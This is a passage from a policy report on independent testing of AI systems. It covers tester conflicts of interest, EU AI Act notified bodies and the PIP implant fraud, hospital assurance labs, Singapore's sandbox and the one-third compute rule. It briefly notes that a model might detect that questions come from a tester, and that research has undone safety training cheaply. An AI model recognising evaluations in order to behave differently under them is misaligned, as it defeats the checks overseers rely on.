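Goodfire's work for OpenAI produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Such work should not count as an independent check, though it may well make models safer.

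### Applying the Gujarat design to AI

None of these arrangements has the main features of the Gujarat experiment. The developer chooses the tester, no central pool pays for the work, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of the tests.

A central pool would be the easiest option to create. A regulator or an industry body could charge each developer a fee based on its revenue and use the money to pay the testers. Developers would still pay for the testing, but a tester would no longer lose income by displeasing one of them. The body running the pool would need its own protection from the developers' influence, since they would be its only source of money.

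Randomly assigning testers is harder for frontier models. Many auditors in Gujarat could measure smoke, but only a few organisations can assess whether a leading model is misaligned. These organisations specialise in different methods, and a team that has spent months learning how a company trains its models is hard to replace. A regulator could instead rotate the teams every few years, or let the developer veto one candidate on security grounds but not choose the replacement.

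Application testing is more like the Gujarat audits, because it involves thousands of products and many firms that could test them. It would also be more exposed to the kind of competition that made New York's garages lenient. If the law required such tests, assigning testers at random would stop deployers from shopping around for a lenient one, though an assigned tester might know little about the deployer's business.

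Repeating some of a tester's tests deters false reports only if getting caught would cost the tester enough. Suppose a tester expects €100,000 of extra business from passing a faulty product, and someone repeats a random fifth of its tests. If a repeat always exposes a false report, the tester gets away with one four times in five, so lying loses money on average only if exposure costs more than 0.8 × €100,000 ÷ 0.2 = €400,000. If a repeat exposes only half of false reports, the threshold rises to €900,000. Losing its licence to test could easily cost a large firm that much, but a small firm with few clients might take the risk.

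The inspectors in Gujarat could also compare two readings from the same chimney, but AI evaluators often disagree in good faith about whether an answer is unsafe, as the weak agreement between automatic judges showed. A lenient tester could pass off its leniency as honest disagreement. Fixing the questions and marking rules before the test would make this harder, as would keeping every answer so that someone else could mark it again.

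### Whether deployers' testers are more independent

If a bank hires a firm to test OpenAI's model before buying it, the firm has no obvious reason to please OpenAI. If the firm and OpenAI's own tester disagree about a fault in the model, the firm deserves more trust. It may still be open to pressure. Stahl and Strausz observe that a seller with a poor product would like to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the fee. OpenAI also controls how much the firm can see, and its terms of service may forbid some of the questions the firm would ask the model.

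When the bank builds a chatbot on the model and offers it to customers, it becomes the seller, and a tester it hires to examine the chatbot has the same conflict of interest as a tester working for OpenAI. In the certification models, a test that Epic commissions on its chart summariser likewise counts as seller certification, even if people describe Epic as a deployer.

Deployers' testers may be less independent in practice than developers' testers. Journalists and other researchers scrutinise METR's reports on Anthropic, but few outsiders will see a test report on a bank's internal assistant. Even the organisers of Singapore's pilot, who insisted on outside testers, never saw the results and so couldn't tell whether a tester had been lenient.

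Hospitals that use a tool they didn't build are better placed to commission an honest test, especially before they buy. If 300 of them contributed €500 each, the €150,000 would cover 750 hours of testing at €200 an hour, ten times the length of a typical application test in Singapore. The tester would depend on 300 clients, none of which would be the supplier. Some hospitals would wait for the results without paying, so the scheme might need the kind of subsidy that makes the buyer-pays arrangement work in theory.

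Such a tester should also not tell the supplier which copy of the product it will examine. Stiftung Warentest used to order products from their manufacturers, until it found that manufacturers were tampering with the test items. It now buys them in shops. An AI tester can do the same by using an ordinary customer's account, with the same version and settings other customers get. A supplier that doesn't know about the test can't prepare for it, although the model might still detect that the questions come from a tester.

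## Notified bodies and testing laboratories in practice

Stiftung Warentest buys products without telling the manufacturer, but official product testing in Europe usually begins with the manufacturer's application. The manufacturer chooses a notified body, signs a contract with it, pays its fees and hands over the files. The EU has long used such bodies for lifts, toys and medical devices, and the AI Act extends the arrangement to some AI applications. The record for medical devices is the most instructive, because one notified body missed a large fraud and the whole system later ran short of capacity.

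### From designation to surveillance

A testing firm that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country. It usually brings a certificate from the national accreditation body, which has checked the firm's staff, methods, records and independence against an international standard. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Under the AI Act, they have two weeks to object to an accredited firm and two months for one that has shown its competence in some other way. If nobody objects, the firm can issue certificates valid throughout the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission gives each body an identification number and publishes a list of what each may assess.

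Suppose a company sells software that picks out wanted people in live video. The notified body starts with the company's quality management system. It asks who decides that a new version is ready, how the company chooses its test data, and what happens when a customer reports a false match. It then reads the technical file, which includes the company's own test results.

A notified body can ask to see the data used for training and testing. If the company's tests don't satisfy the body, it can demand more tests or run its own. It gets access to the trained model only if other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with that year's changes marked.

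A certificate lasts up to four years for a system like this one, and up to five for AI in a regulated product such as a medical device. The notified body audits the company periodically, and the company has to report changes that could affect compliance. The notified body therefore spends much of its time judging whether someone else tested properly, and it may run few tests itself.

Procedures specific to AI are still incomplete. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), refers companies to general international standards on conformity assessment and describes a European framework for AI as still under development.

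### Which AI systems need a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act sorts high-risk systems into several routes.

| What the provider sells | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| System for another listed high-risk use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or exam marking | The provider itself |
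| AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body |
| Foundation model on its own | Nobody, because the procedure doesn't apply |

If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority assesses it instead of a notified body. Most other high-risk systems are sold without an outside assessment. A company whose software rejects job applicants, for example, assesses the product itself and signs the declaration of conformity.

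Biometric companies have less choice than it appears in the table. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Unless the others are published before the rules start to apply, a biometric company can't meet the condition for assessing itself.

Whether a hospital's chart summariser needs assessment by a notified body depends on whether it counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. Software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment under the device rules. A tool sold only to save reading time might fall outside those rules, even if physicians use both in much the same way.

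### Why there is no certificate for a foundation model

Conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the legal requirements for its intended purpose. A foundation model has no single purpose, and the AI Act regulates it in a separate chapter, which the Commission enforces. The Commission hasn't yet requested harmonised standards for models.

A notified body's designation has to state which kinds of AI it may assess, using a list of codes that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act. None of the codes covers a model that is not part of an AI system. The list contains 11 codes for regulated products, three for biometric systems and eight for types of technology. One of the eight covers generative AI systems, "including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models", and another covers emerging technologies such as agents.

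A notified body that assesses a medical chatbot may well examine the underlying model closely, but its certificate covers only the chatbot. If 50 such products use the same model, several bodies may examine it repeatedly, and none can issue a certificate for the model that would spare the others the work.

The regulation comes closest to joining oversight of the model and the system when one company or corporate group makes both. The Commission's AI Office then supervises the system. If the system also needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts this to a notified body acting on its behalf. This will mostly concern biometric systems, since the rule generally leaves AI in regulated products to national authorities. The company pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can take the job away at once if the body does it badly, so the body has a reason to satisfy the Commission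 as well as the company.

The TÜV organisations, Germany's traditional inspection companies, want to go further. In September 2026 their association, TÜV-Verband, called for compulsory tests of the most powerful models before release, run by public authorities or by independent testing organisations under a public mandate. Its white paper *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, written with the TÜV AI.Lab, also calls for independent testing. The association adds that testers need to build up their own expertise. Its members would presumably compete for the work, but a public mandate would at least stop developers from choosing their own testers.

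### Designations so far and the 2026 changes

The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but few bodies, if any, are likely to be designated by December 2026. Shortly before the 2026 regulation was adopted, the European Association of Medical devices Notified Bodies (Team-NB) wrote that designation procedures might be able to start in early 2027. It complained that legislators had left almost two years largely unused. Germany's law implementing the AI Act passed the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, as TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports.

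Team-NB had warned of this for some time. In its *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it welcomed talks between member states about coordinating designations because time was already short. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association had warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act.

To speed things up, the 2026 regulation lets a body make one application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this. The body can reuse documents from earlier designations, and one AI designation covers all the product laws for which the body is already authorised. Bodies must also accept a simplified technical file from smaller companies.

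The most useful change may be a temporary one that lets bodies already authorised for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products before they have their AI designation. Their existing authorisation must have included checks of their independence and competence, and they must apply for the AI designation by 28 January 2028.

The drafting may leave a gap. The regulation's explanatory text describes this power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, but the high-risk rules for such products apply only from August 2028, about six months after it would end. The article itself sets a deadline for applying, but it is unclear whether the power then lapses. A body that has applied in time but is still waiting for an answer would want this clarified.

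Other changes reduce the demand for assessments. Machinery has moved to its own regime, and AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody. A manufacturer also doesn't have to use a notified body just because its product includes high-risk AI, if the product's own law allows another route. But to take that route, the manufacturer has to apply standards covering all the AI requirements, and most of those standards don't exist yet.

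### Breast implants and the factory visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made breast implants that some 300,000 or more women received worldwide. The approved design used a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures, French inspectors visited the factory and discovered the fraud.

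TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. Its staff visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Before each visit, PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone and prepared paperwork that mentioned only the approved gel. A French criminal court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of his victims.

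Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have found that PIP wasn't buying the approved gel. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the device directive required of a notified body.

In February 2017 the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

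Under the ruling, a notified body's duty begins only when evidence turns up, which gives the body little reason to look for evidence. Eight visits arranged in advance may never uncover any at a factory that knows how to prepare for them.

National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason for suspicion. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in October 2018, and the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021. That was 11 years after the inspectors' visit, and courts still had to decide individual women's compensation.

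The EU's 2017 medical device regulation closed much of the gap. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The AI Act's surveillance rules require periodic audits and allow further tests, but don't require any audit to be unannounced. AI in a medical device is subject to both sets of rules, while a stand-alone biometric system is subject only to the AI Act's weaker ones.

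An AI provider could commit a very similar fraud by obtaining a certificate for an application that uses an expensive foundation model, then sending most customers' requests to a cheaper one. The quality manual, the test results and the demonstration would all be in order. Schmitt's suggestion would work here too, because an auditor could compare the bills from the model's developer with the number of answers the provider sold. The auditor could also ask questions through an ordinary customer account. Both checks are cheap, but an audit limited to documents would include neither.

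### When there are too few assessors

The 2017 device regulation was partly a response to PIP. It tightened the requirements for manufacturers and made every notified body reapply for designation. The EU had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. New designations came slowly, and by 2025 about 50 bodies could certify under the new regulation.

Manufacturers also needed new certificates for products they already sold. In January 2023 the Commission reported that almost 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules were still valid in October 2022. About 17,000 of them would expire in the first five months of 2024. Notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace, the Commission expected them to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, less than a third of the number needed if each old certificate had to be replaced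 by one new one.

MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, surveyed its industry in 2022 and found that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as under the old rules. Some small firms said they couldn't find a notified body willing to take them. The association was campaigning for relief, so its survey isn't neutral, but the Commission's figures are consistent with its findings. Specialists in children's heart disease warned that manufacturers were withdrawing instruments that sold in small numbers.

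Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, which are commonly hundreds of euros an hour. At €300 an hour, 200 hours of work on a file would cost €60,000. Spread over the first year's sales, that is 60 cents per device for a company that sells 100,000 and €600 per device for one that sells 100. A busy notified body may also prefer a large manufacturer with 50 products to a start-up with one, because it has to learn each new client's procedures.

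In March 2023 legislators relented and extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for the others, provided the manufacturer had applied for a certificate in time. This kept useful products in hospitals, but it also let products stay on the market for years with certificates issued under the rules that had failed to stop PIP.

The AI Act could run into the same trouble. If designation starts in January 2027 and takes a year, and a manufacturer then waits the 13 to 18 months reported for devices, it would get its certificate between February and July 2029, six to eleven months after the rules begin to apply. The temporary power for existing bodies could save the year spent on designation, if those bodies have enough people who understand AI. Team-NB also expects missing standards to make each assessment more complex, and foresees bottlenecks and a failed implementation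 for medical devices if nothing changes. Its members have an interest in quick designation, but the timeline above supports their concern about delays.

Another provision shortens the queue but gives manufacturers a good reason to launch early. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type without a new certificate as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption should matter less for products whose makers often replace the underlying model, because a new model may well count as a significant change.

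The Commission proposed further reforms of the device rules in December 2025, including ending the fixed five-year life of certificates and lowering fees for the smallest firms. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband objected that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group asked for notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, so that they can concentrate on the riskiest products. That seems sensible whatever happens to the other proposals, because scarce assessors do the most good where failures are most likely.

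A law requiring outside tests of every application could repeat the shortage on a larger scale. At 75 hours per test, as in Singapore's pilot, a thousand tests would require about 50 full-time testers working 1,500 hours a year. If each test grew into a 400-hour certification, the same number of tests would require about 267 testers. Requiring less paperwork per product might therefore increase capacity as much as training more assessors would.

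### Laboratories that hospitals could share

Hospitals could also share a laboratory that tests a product once on records from several of them. This would be closer to real use than the developer's test and cheaper than hundreds of separate trials. The best-known plan comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group whose members include health systems, universities and technology companies.

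In December 2023, Nigam Shah, Michael Pencina and others involved in CHAI proposed a nationwide network of health AI assurance laboratories in the medical journal *JAMA*, with federal health officials among the co-authors. Developers would submit a model, and a laboratory would test it on data the developer hadn't seen to show how well it worked for different groups of patients. Laboratories could also help hospitals monitor a model after installing it. In 2024 CHAI published a template for a short label describing each product, and draft rules for certifying laboratories, which would have to disclose conflicts of interest.

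Some objections concerned who would run the laboratories. The organisations with enough patient data are mostly large academic hospitals, and several of them develop AI products or work with technology companies that do. A start-up might have to show its product to a competitor and pay for the test. Republican members of Congress objected that large companies could use the network to shape the rules for small ones. Disclosing conflicts of interest doesn't remove them, though a laboratory could reduce them by refusing products that compete with its owner's. With only a few laboratories, however, a start-up might then find none willing to test its product.

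Other critics doubted that the results would hold for each hospital's own patients. Epic's updated sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different sites, so a laboratory average would not have given each hospital the right threshold. Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that hospitals should replace one-off external validation with recurring local validation. Shah and Pencina also co-wrote that article. The two proposals are compatible if the laboratory does the work that hospitals have in common and leaves local questions to each hospital.

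Many hospitals don't validate models locally. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models, mostly supplied by the maker of their electronic records. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks. If every hospital were required to validate locally, the poorest ones couldn't comply, and test data from a laboratory at a rich university hospital is least likely to represent their patients.

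Dividing the work between a laboratory and the deployers would save a lot of time. If 300 hospitals each spent 75 hours testing the same chart summariser, the total would be 22,500 hours. If a laboratory instead spent 750 hours on a thorough test and each hospital spent 15 on a local check, the total would be 5,250.

The two tests would also find different faults. If checking a summary against the chart takes ten minutes, the laboratory could check 4,500 summaries and have about a 99% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. A hospital that checked 90 would have only a 9% chance of seeing that error, but it would have a 99% chance of seeing one that affected 5% of its own summaries. Such an error might arise because the hospital's nurses use an abbreviation that never appears in the laboratory's records, in which case the laboratory could not find it.

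CHAI has since put more of its effort into helping hospitals with their own checks. In 2025 it partnered with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and in September they published guidance on using AI responsibly. They advised hospitals to find out how a supplier tested its product, assess risks and bias, and monitor quality after installation. A voluntary certification for hospitals was to follow. The national network of laboratories hasn't developed on the scale proposed in 2023, and the Trump administration's health department has distanced itself from the coalition. The Joint Commission's involvement may have more effect than the laboratories would have had, because its surveyors already inspect hospitals.

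### Singapore's sandbox

Singapore took a lighter approach by helping deployers find testers. After a pilot with 17 deployers, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation opened a permanent scheme in July 2025. According to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an AI application qualifies if it uses a language model, or a model that also handles images or sound, and is live or heading for live use. The organisers must also be able to learn something new from testing it. The deployer and a specialist tester then work together for up to three months and publish a case study or report.

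Like the pilot, the sandbox leaves out foundation models. Despite its name, it provides no software environment for running tests, and passing through it doesn't count as regulatory approval. Deployers therefore have one less reason to look for a lenient tester, but they can also keep selling a product that performs badly in testing.

The sandbox's main advantage over private testing is that its cases are published. A bank that reads how another bank tested a similar assistant can reuse the method, even if not the result. Because each case must contribute something new, the published cases are more varied, but the sandbox can't serve as a routine testing service. A customer-service chatbot much like those already tested would probably not qualify, even though its customers need it to work just as much.

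Germany's TÜV organisations will jointly begin routine, voluntary certification of AI systems in specific uses in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. This follows trials with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care-advice service. In a survey for TÜV, 73% of respondents considered such certificates important, but this doesn't show how many companies would pay for one.

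### Who checks the testers

Anyone can call themselves an AI tester. Accreditation would help deployers identify competent ones, and the usual standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, already exists. An accredited laboratory has to show that its methods measure what they should, that its staff can carry them out and that it knows how uncertain its results are. It also tests the same items as other laboratories so that their results can be compared. If nine laboratories find about 40 parts per million of lead in a paint sample and a tenth finds 90, the tenth has to explain the difference.

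AI testers could run the same kind of comparison. An accreditation body could send ten firms the same chatbot and the same 500 answers, some of which experts had already marked as unsafe. This would reveal firms that mark too leniently. It would reveal less about how well a firm thinks up questions, which is much of the skill in application testing. To test that, the accreditation body could plant a few known faults in the chatbot and count how many each firm found.

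The British government considered accreditation in its 2025 plan for third-party AI assurance, but decided to start by bringing together a group to develop a code of ethics and a list of skills for the profession. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Its caution is understandable, because accreditation works best when people agree on the method, and accrediting firms too early might confirm little more than that they keep good records. Official designation doesn't guarantee thorough checks either, since TÜV Rheinland had it and still didn't read PIP's invoices.

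A Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, would have offered a much bigger reward for passing a test. In its original form, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some injury claims. It didn't become law that year. Developers would have wanted these certificates, but would also have had good reason to choose the easiest certifier, as New York's drivers did. The more a certificate protects its holder, the more closely the state has to watch whoever issues it, for example by sending certifiers products with known faults and withdrawing approval from those that miss too many.

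## How current law divides the duty to test

Under the laws in force in Europe and the United States, companies mostly test their own AI, and public authorities mostly read the companies' documentation. The EU's AI Act divides the duties in the most detail, with one set for foundation models and another for high-risk applications.

### What every model developer must pass on

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a foundation model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Firms that build on the model get separate documents. According to the Commission, these cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, integration instructions, and the kind and origin of the data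 used in training and testing.

Evaluation results appear in the first set but not in the Commission's list for the second. A hospital's software supplier could therefore learn where the test data came from without learning how the model scored. The second set must help firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations, which is hard without some results, so a good developer will probably include them. But the Act doesn't clearly entitle anyone downstream to the evidence they would need before relying on the developer's tests.

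Article 53 also doesn't list any tests a developer must run. A developer that tested very little could comply by describing its few tests honestly.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model is among the most powerful. A licence doesn't qualify for this exemption if it bars commercial use or makes firms with very many users ask for separate permission. A firm that downloads an exempt model can examine its weights, but has no right to the developer's test records.

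### Evaluations of the most powerful models

Article 55 also requires developers to test models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add models that took fewer. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to count, but it can't avoid the duty by pointing to its safeguards, which makes sense because someone may later remove them.

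The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including attacks by its own testers, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary and sets out specific steps for meeting these duties.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to evaluate each systemic risk themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it too. They don't need outsiders if, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. They can also go ahead without outsiders if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide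 whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a great deal because few organisations can assess a leading model. The code also lets the developer choose its evaluator, the same arrangement that produced false audits in Gujarat. Another measure partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the first exception.

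The code also covers checking within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that a developer must assign responsibility for four jobs: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people who do these jobs must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. An internal checker would need the computing power to repeat a colleague's test.

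A developer that hasn't signed the code has to show that it complies in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more questions from the AI Office and more requests for access to its models. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict sales. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027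 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked the leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Office will learn from the answers how developers describe their tests, but it would have to evaluate some models itself to check those descriptions.

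The EU's AI Office has few people to test models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If 36 people each worked 1,500 hours a year and only ran tests, they could complete 27 tests of 2,000 hours each, while ten developers that each released four versions a year would produce 40 models. The unit could still repeat a random sample of the developers' tests, as engineers did with the audits in Gujarat.

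The AI Office has opened a channel through which firms that build on a model can report a developer that hasn't met its duties under Articles 53 to 55. These reports can help the office decide which developers to investigate. A software firm that received useless documentation could complain through this channel, though it might hesitate to report its only supplier.

### Testing and monitoring high-risk applications

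The European Union's main rules for AI applications don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

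Once the rules apply, the provider (the firm that builds the application) must test it before selling it or putting it into use, with measures and pass marks chosen in advance to suit its purpose. Most providers will then assess their own compliance under the procedures in Article 43. Providers must also keep collecting evidence of how the application performs with its users.

Article 26 gives the organisation that uses the system a lighter set of duties. The organisation must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, monitor it and report serious incidents. If the organisation controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. But it doesn't have to test the system itself before using it. A hospital that only monitors Epic's sepsis model might get months of bad alerts before discovering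 that the model's threshold is wrong.

A user also becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the new use is high-risk. For example, if a company buys an assistant that summarises documents and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants, the company has to do the provider's tests. The original seller must then supply information, reasonable technical access and other help, but it can avoid this duty by clearly stating in its terms beforehand that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

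Article 25 works best when a product has a definite purpose. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, defines that purpose as whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes systems have clear boundaries and stable risks, an assumption that fits agents badly. For example, an employee might ask an agent sold for general office work to look into a customer's debts. It isn't obvious whether the employer has then changed the agent's purpose, or who should have tested it for this task.

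### The one-third rule

Further training changes the model as well as the application. Under the AI Act, a modified model can count as a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that a downstream firm takes on a model developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

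Computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. A common estimate is six operations per parameter, or weight, for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens would have taken

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

A firm that retrained all of the model's parameters would reach the threshold of 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by training it on five trillion more tokens. Hardly any firm outside the AI industry has that much text.

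If a firm doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation training the original model took, it uses a third of the threshold in the rules, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for any other.

A firm whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the firm must meet all the obligations in Article 55, including the evaluations. The European Commission (2025) justifies this by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and so should test what happens when customers train its model further.

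The rule applies only to downstream firms. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original developer never creates a new model, and the developer remains responsible for the same model throughout. A downstream firm can also become the model's provider without training anything, if it builds the model into a product for the EU after the developer has clearly excluded the EU market.

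### Whether computation tracks risk

The advantage of the rule is that a firm can usually work out its duties before it starts. Large training runs also tend to add capabilities, and firms that can afford them can afford tests. But many dangerous changes are cheap. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites research in which people undid a model's safety training at low cost while largely preserving its abilities.

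Cheap changes can also make a model more capable. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung describe a review by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Most of them raised benchmark scores by more than training with five times the computation would have. The further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If computation is proportional to cost, such a change uses less than 1/33 of the computation needed to reach the Commission's threshold. Software that connects a model to tools and lets it work as an agent may need no further training.

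Comparing a modification with the original can also produce odd results. A firm that uses 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to modify a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> becomes a provider, while one that uses 10<sup>24</sup> on a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> does not, although it has done 20 times as much training on a far more capable model. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat firms that modify large models more harshly. The relative limit is fair to the firms, but it has little to do with how dangerous the modified model is. A firm could also avoid becoming a provider by keeping its modification just under a third of the original computation.

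The line works fairly well for deciding who should document a model, because a firm that has added a third as much training knows things about the model that the developer doesn't. It is a poor guide to who should repeat the safety tests. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the line at present and may change its approach. The guidelines aren't binding, and their underlying test is whether a modification changes the model significantly, so the Commission could try to apply the duties to a small but dangerous modification. But it has told firms that most further training won't make them providers, and a firm below the line would have reason to feel misled.

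### A bank that adapts a model for lending

Suppose a bank in the EU downloads the 70-billion-parameter model and trains it further on 50,000 old loan files of about 1,000 tokens each. The new version reads a person's application and recommends approving or refusing the loan, and a loan officer decides.

The original training took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so Article 55 probably doesn't apply to the developer. Article 53 requires the developer to document the model, but if the model's licence is truly open-source, the developer doesn't have to give the bank anything about its tests.

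The bank's training takes 6 × 70 billion × 50 million = 2.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a hundred thousand times less than the one-third threshold, so the bank is not the provider of a new model. It is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk application, because it developed the system for its own use and the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. From December 2027 it must test the application, assess its own compliance and monitor the results. Under Article 27 it must also consider, before first use, how the system could affect applicants' fundamental rights. The national financial supervisor will normally check compliance, but it doesn't have to approve the tests before the bank starts lending.

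If the bank had bought a finished credit tool, the seller would do the provider's tests and the bank would mainly monitor the tool. If the bank had instead bought a general assistant and used it to judge borrowers, Article 25 would make the bank the provider.

This division is mostly sensible, since the bank has the loan records and knows its own lending rules. But it leaves several gaps.

Nobody has to check whether the further training weakened the model's safeguards, because the bank has to test only for risks in lending. Using the same model in a customer chatbot is normally not a high-risk use, so the Act would require the bank to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, but not to test the chatbot's answers.

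The bank may also lack evidence about the original model. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs. But a bank that downloads a model gets a standard licence and may never speak to the developer. If the bank uses a hosted model, the developer can change it after the bank has tested it. The change may count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment, which the bank can do only if it notices the change.

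A single bank may have too few applicants to detect discrimination. Suppose the system recommends loans for 60% of 2,000 equally qualified majority applicants and 56% of 100 minority applicants. The gap of four percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about five, so it could easily be chance. If 20 banks had the same figures and pooled them, the gap would be about three and a half times its standard error. The 2026 regulation lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary. But the Act doesn't require banks to pool their results, or anyone to check whether banks that use the same model turn down the same people.

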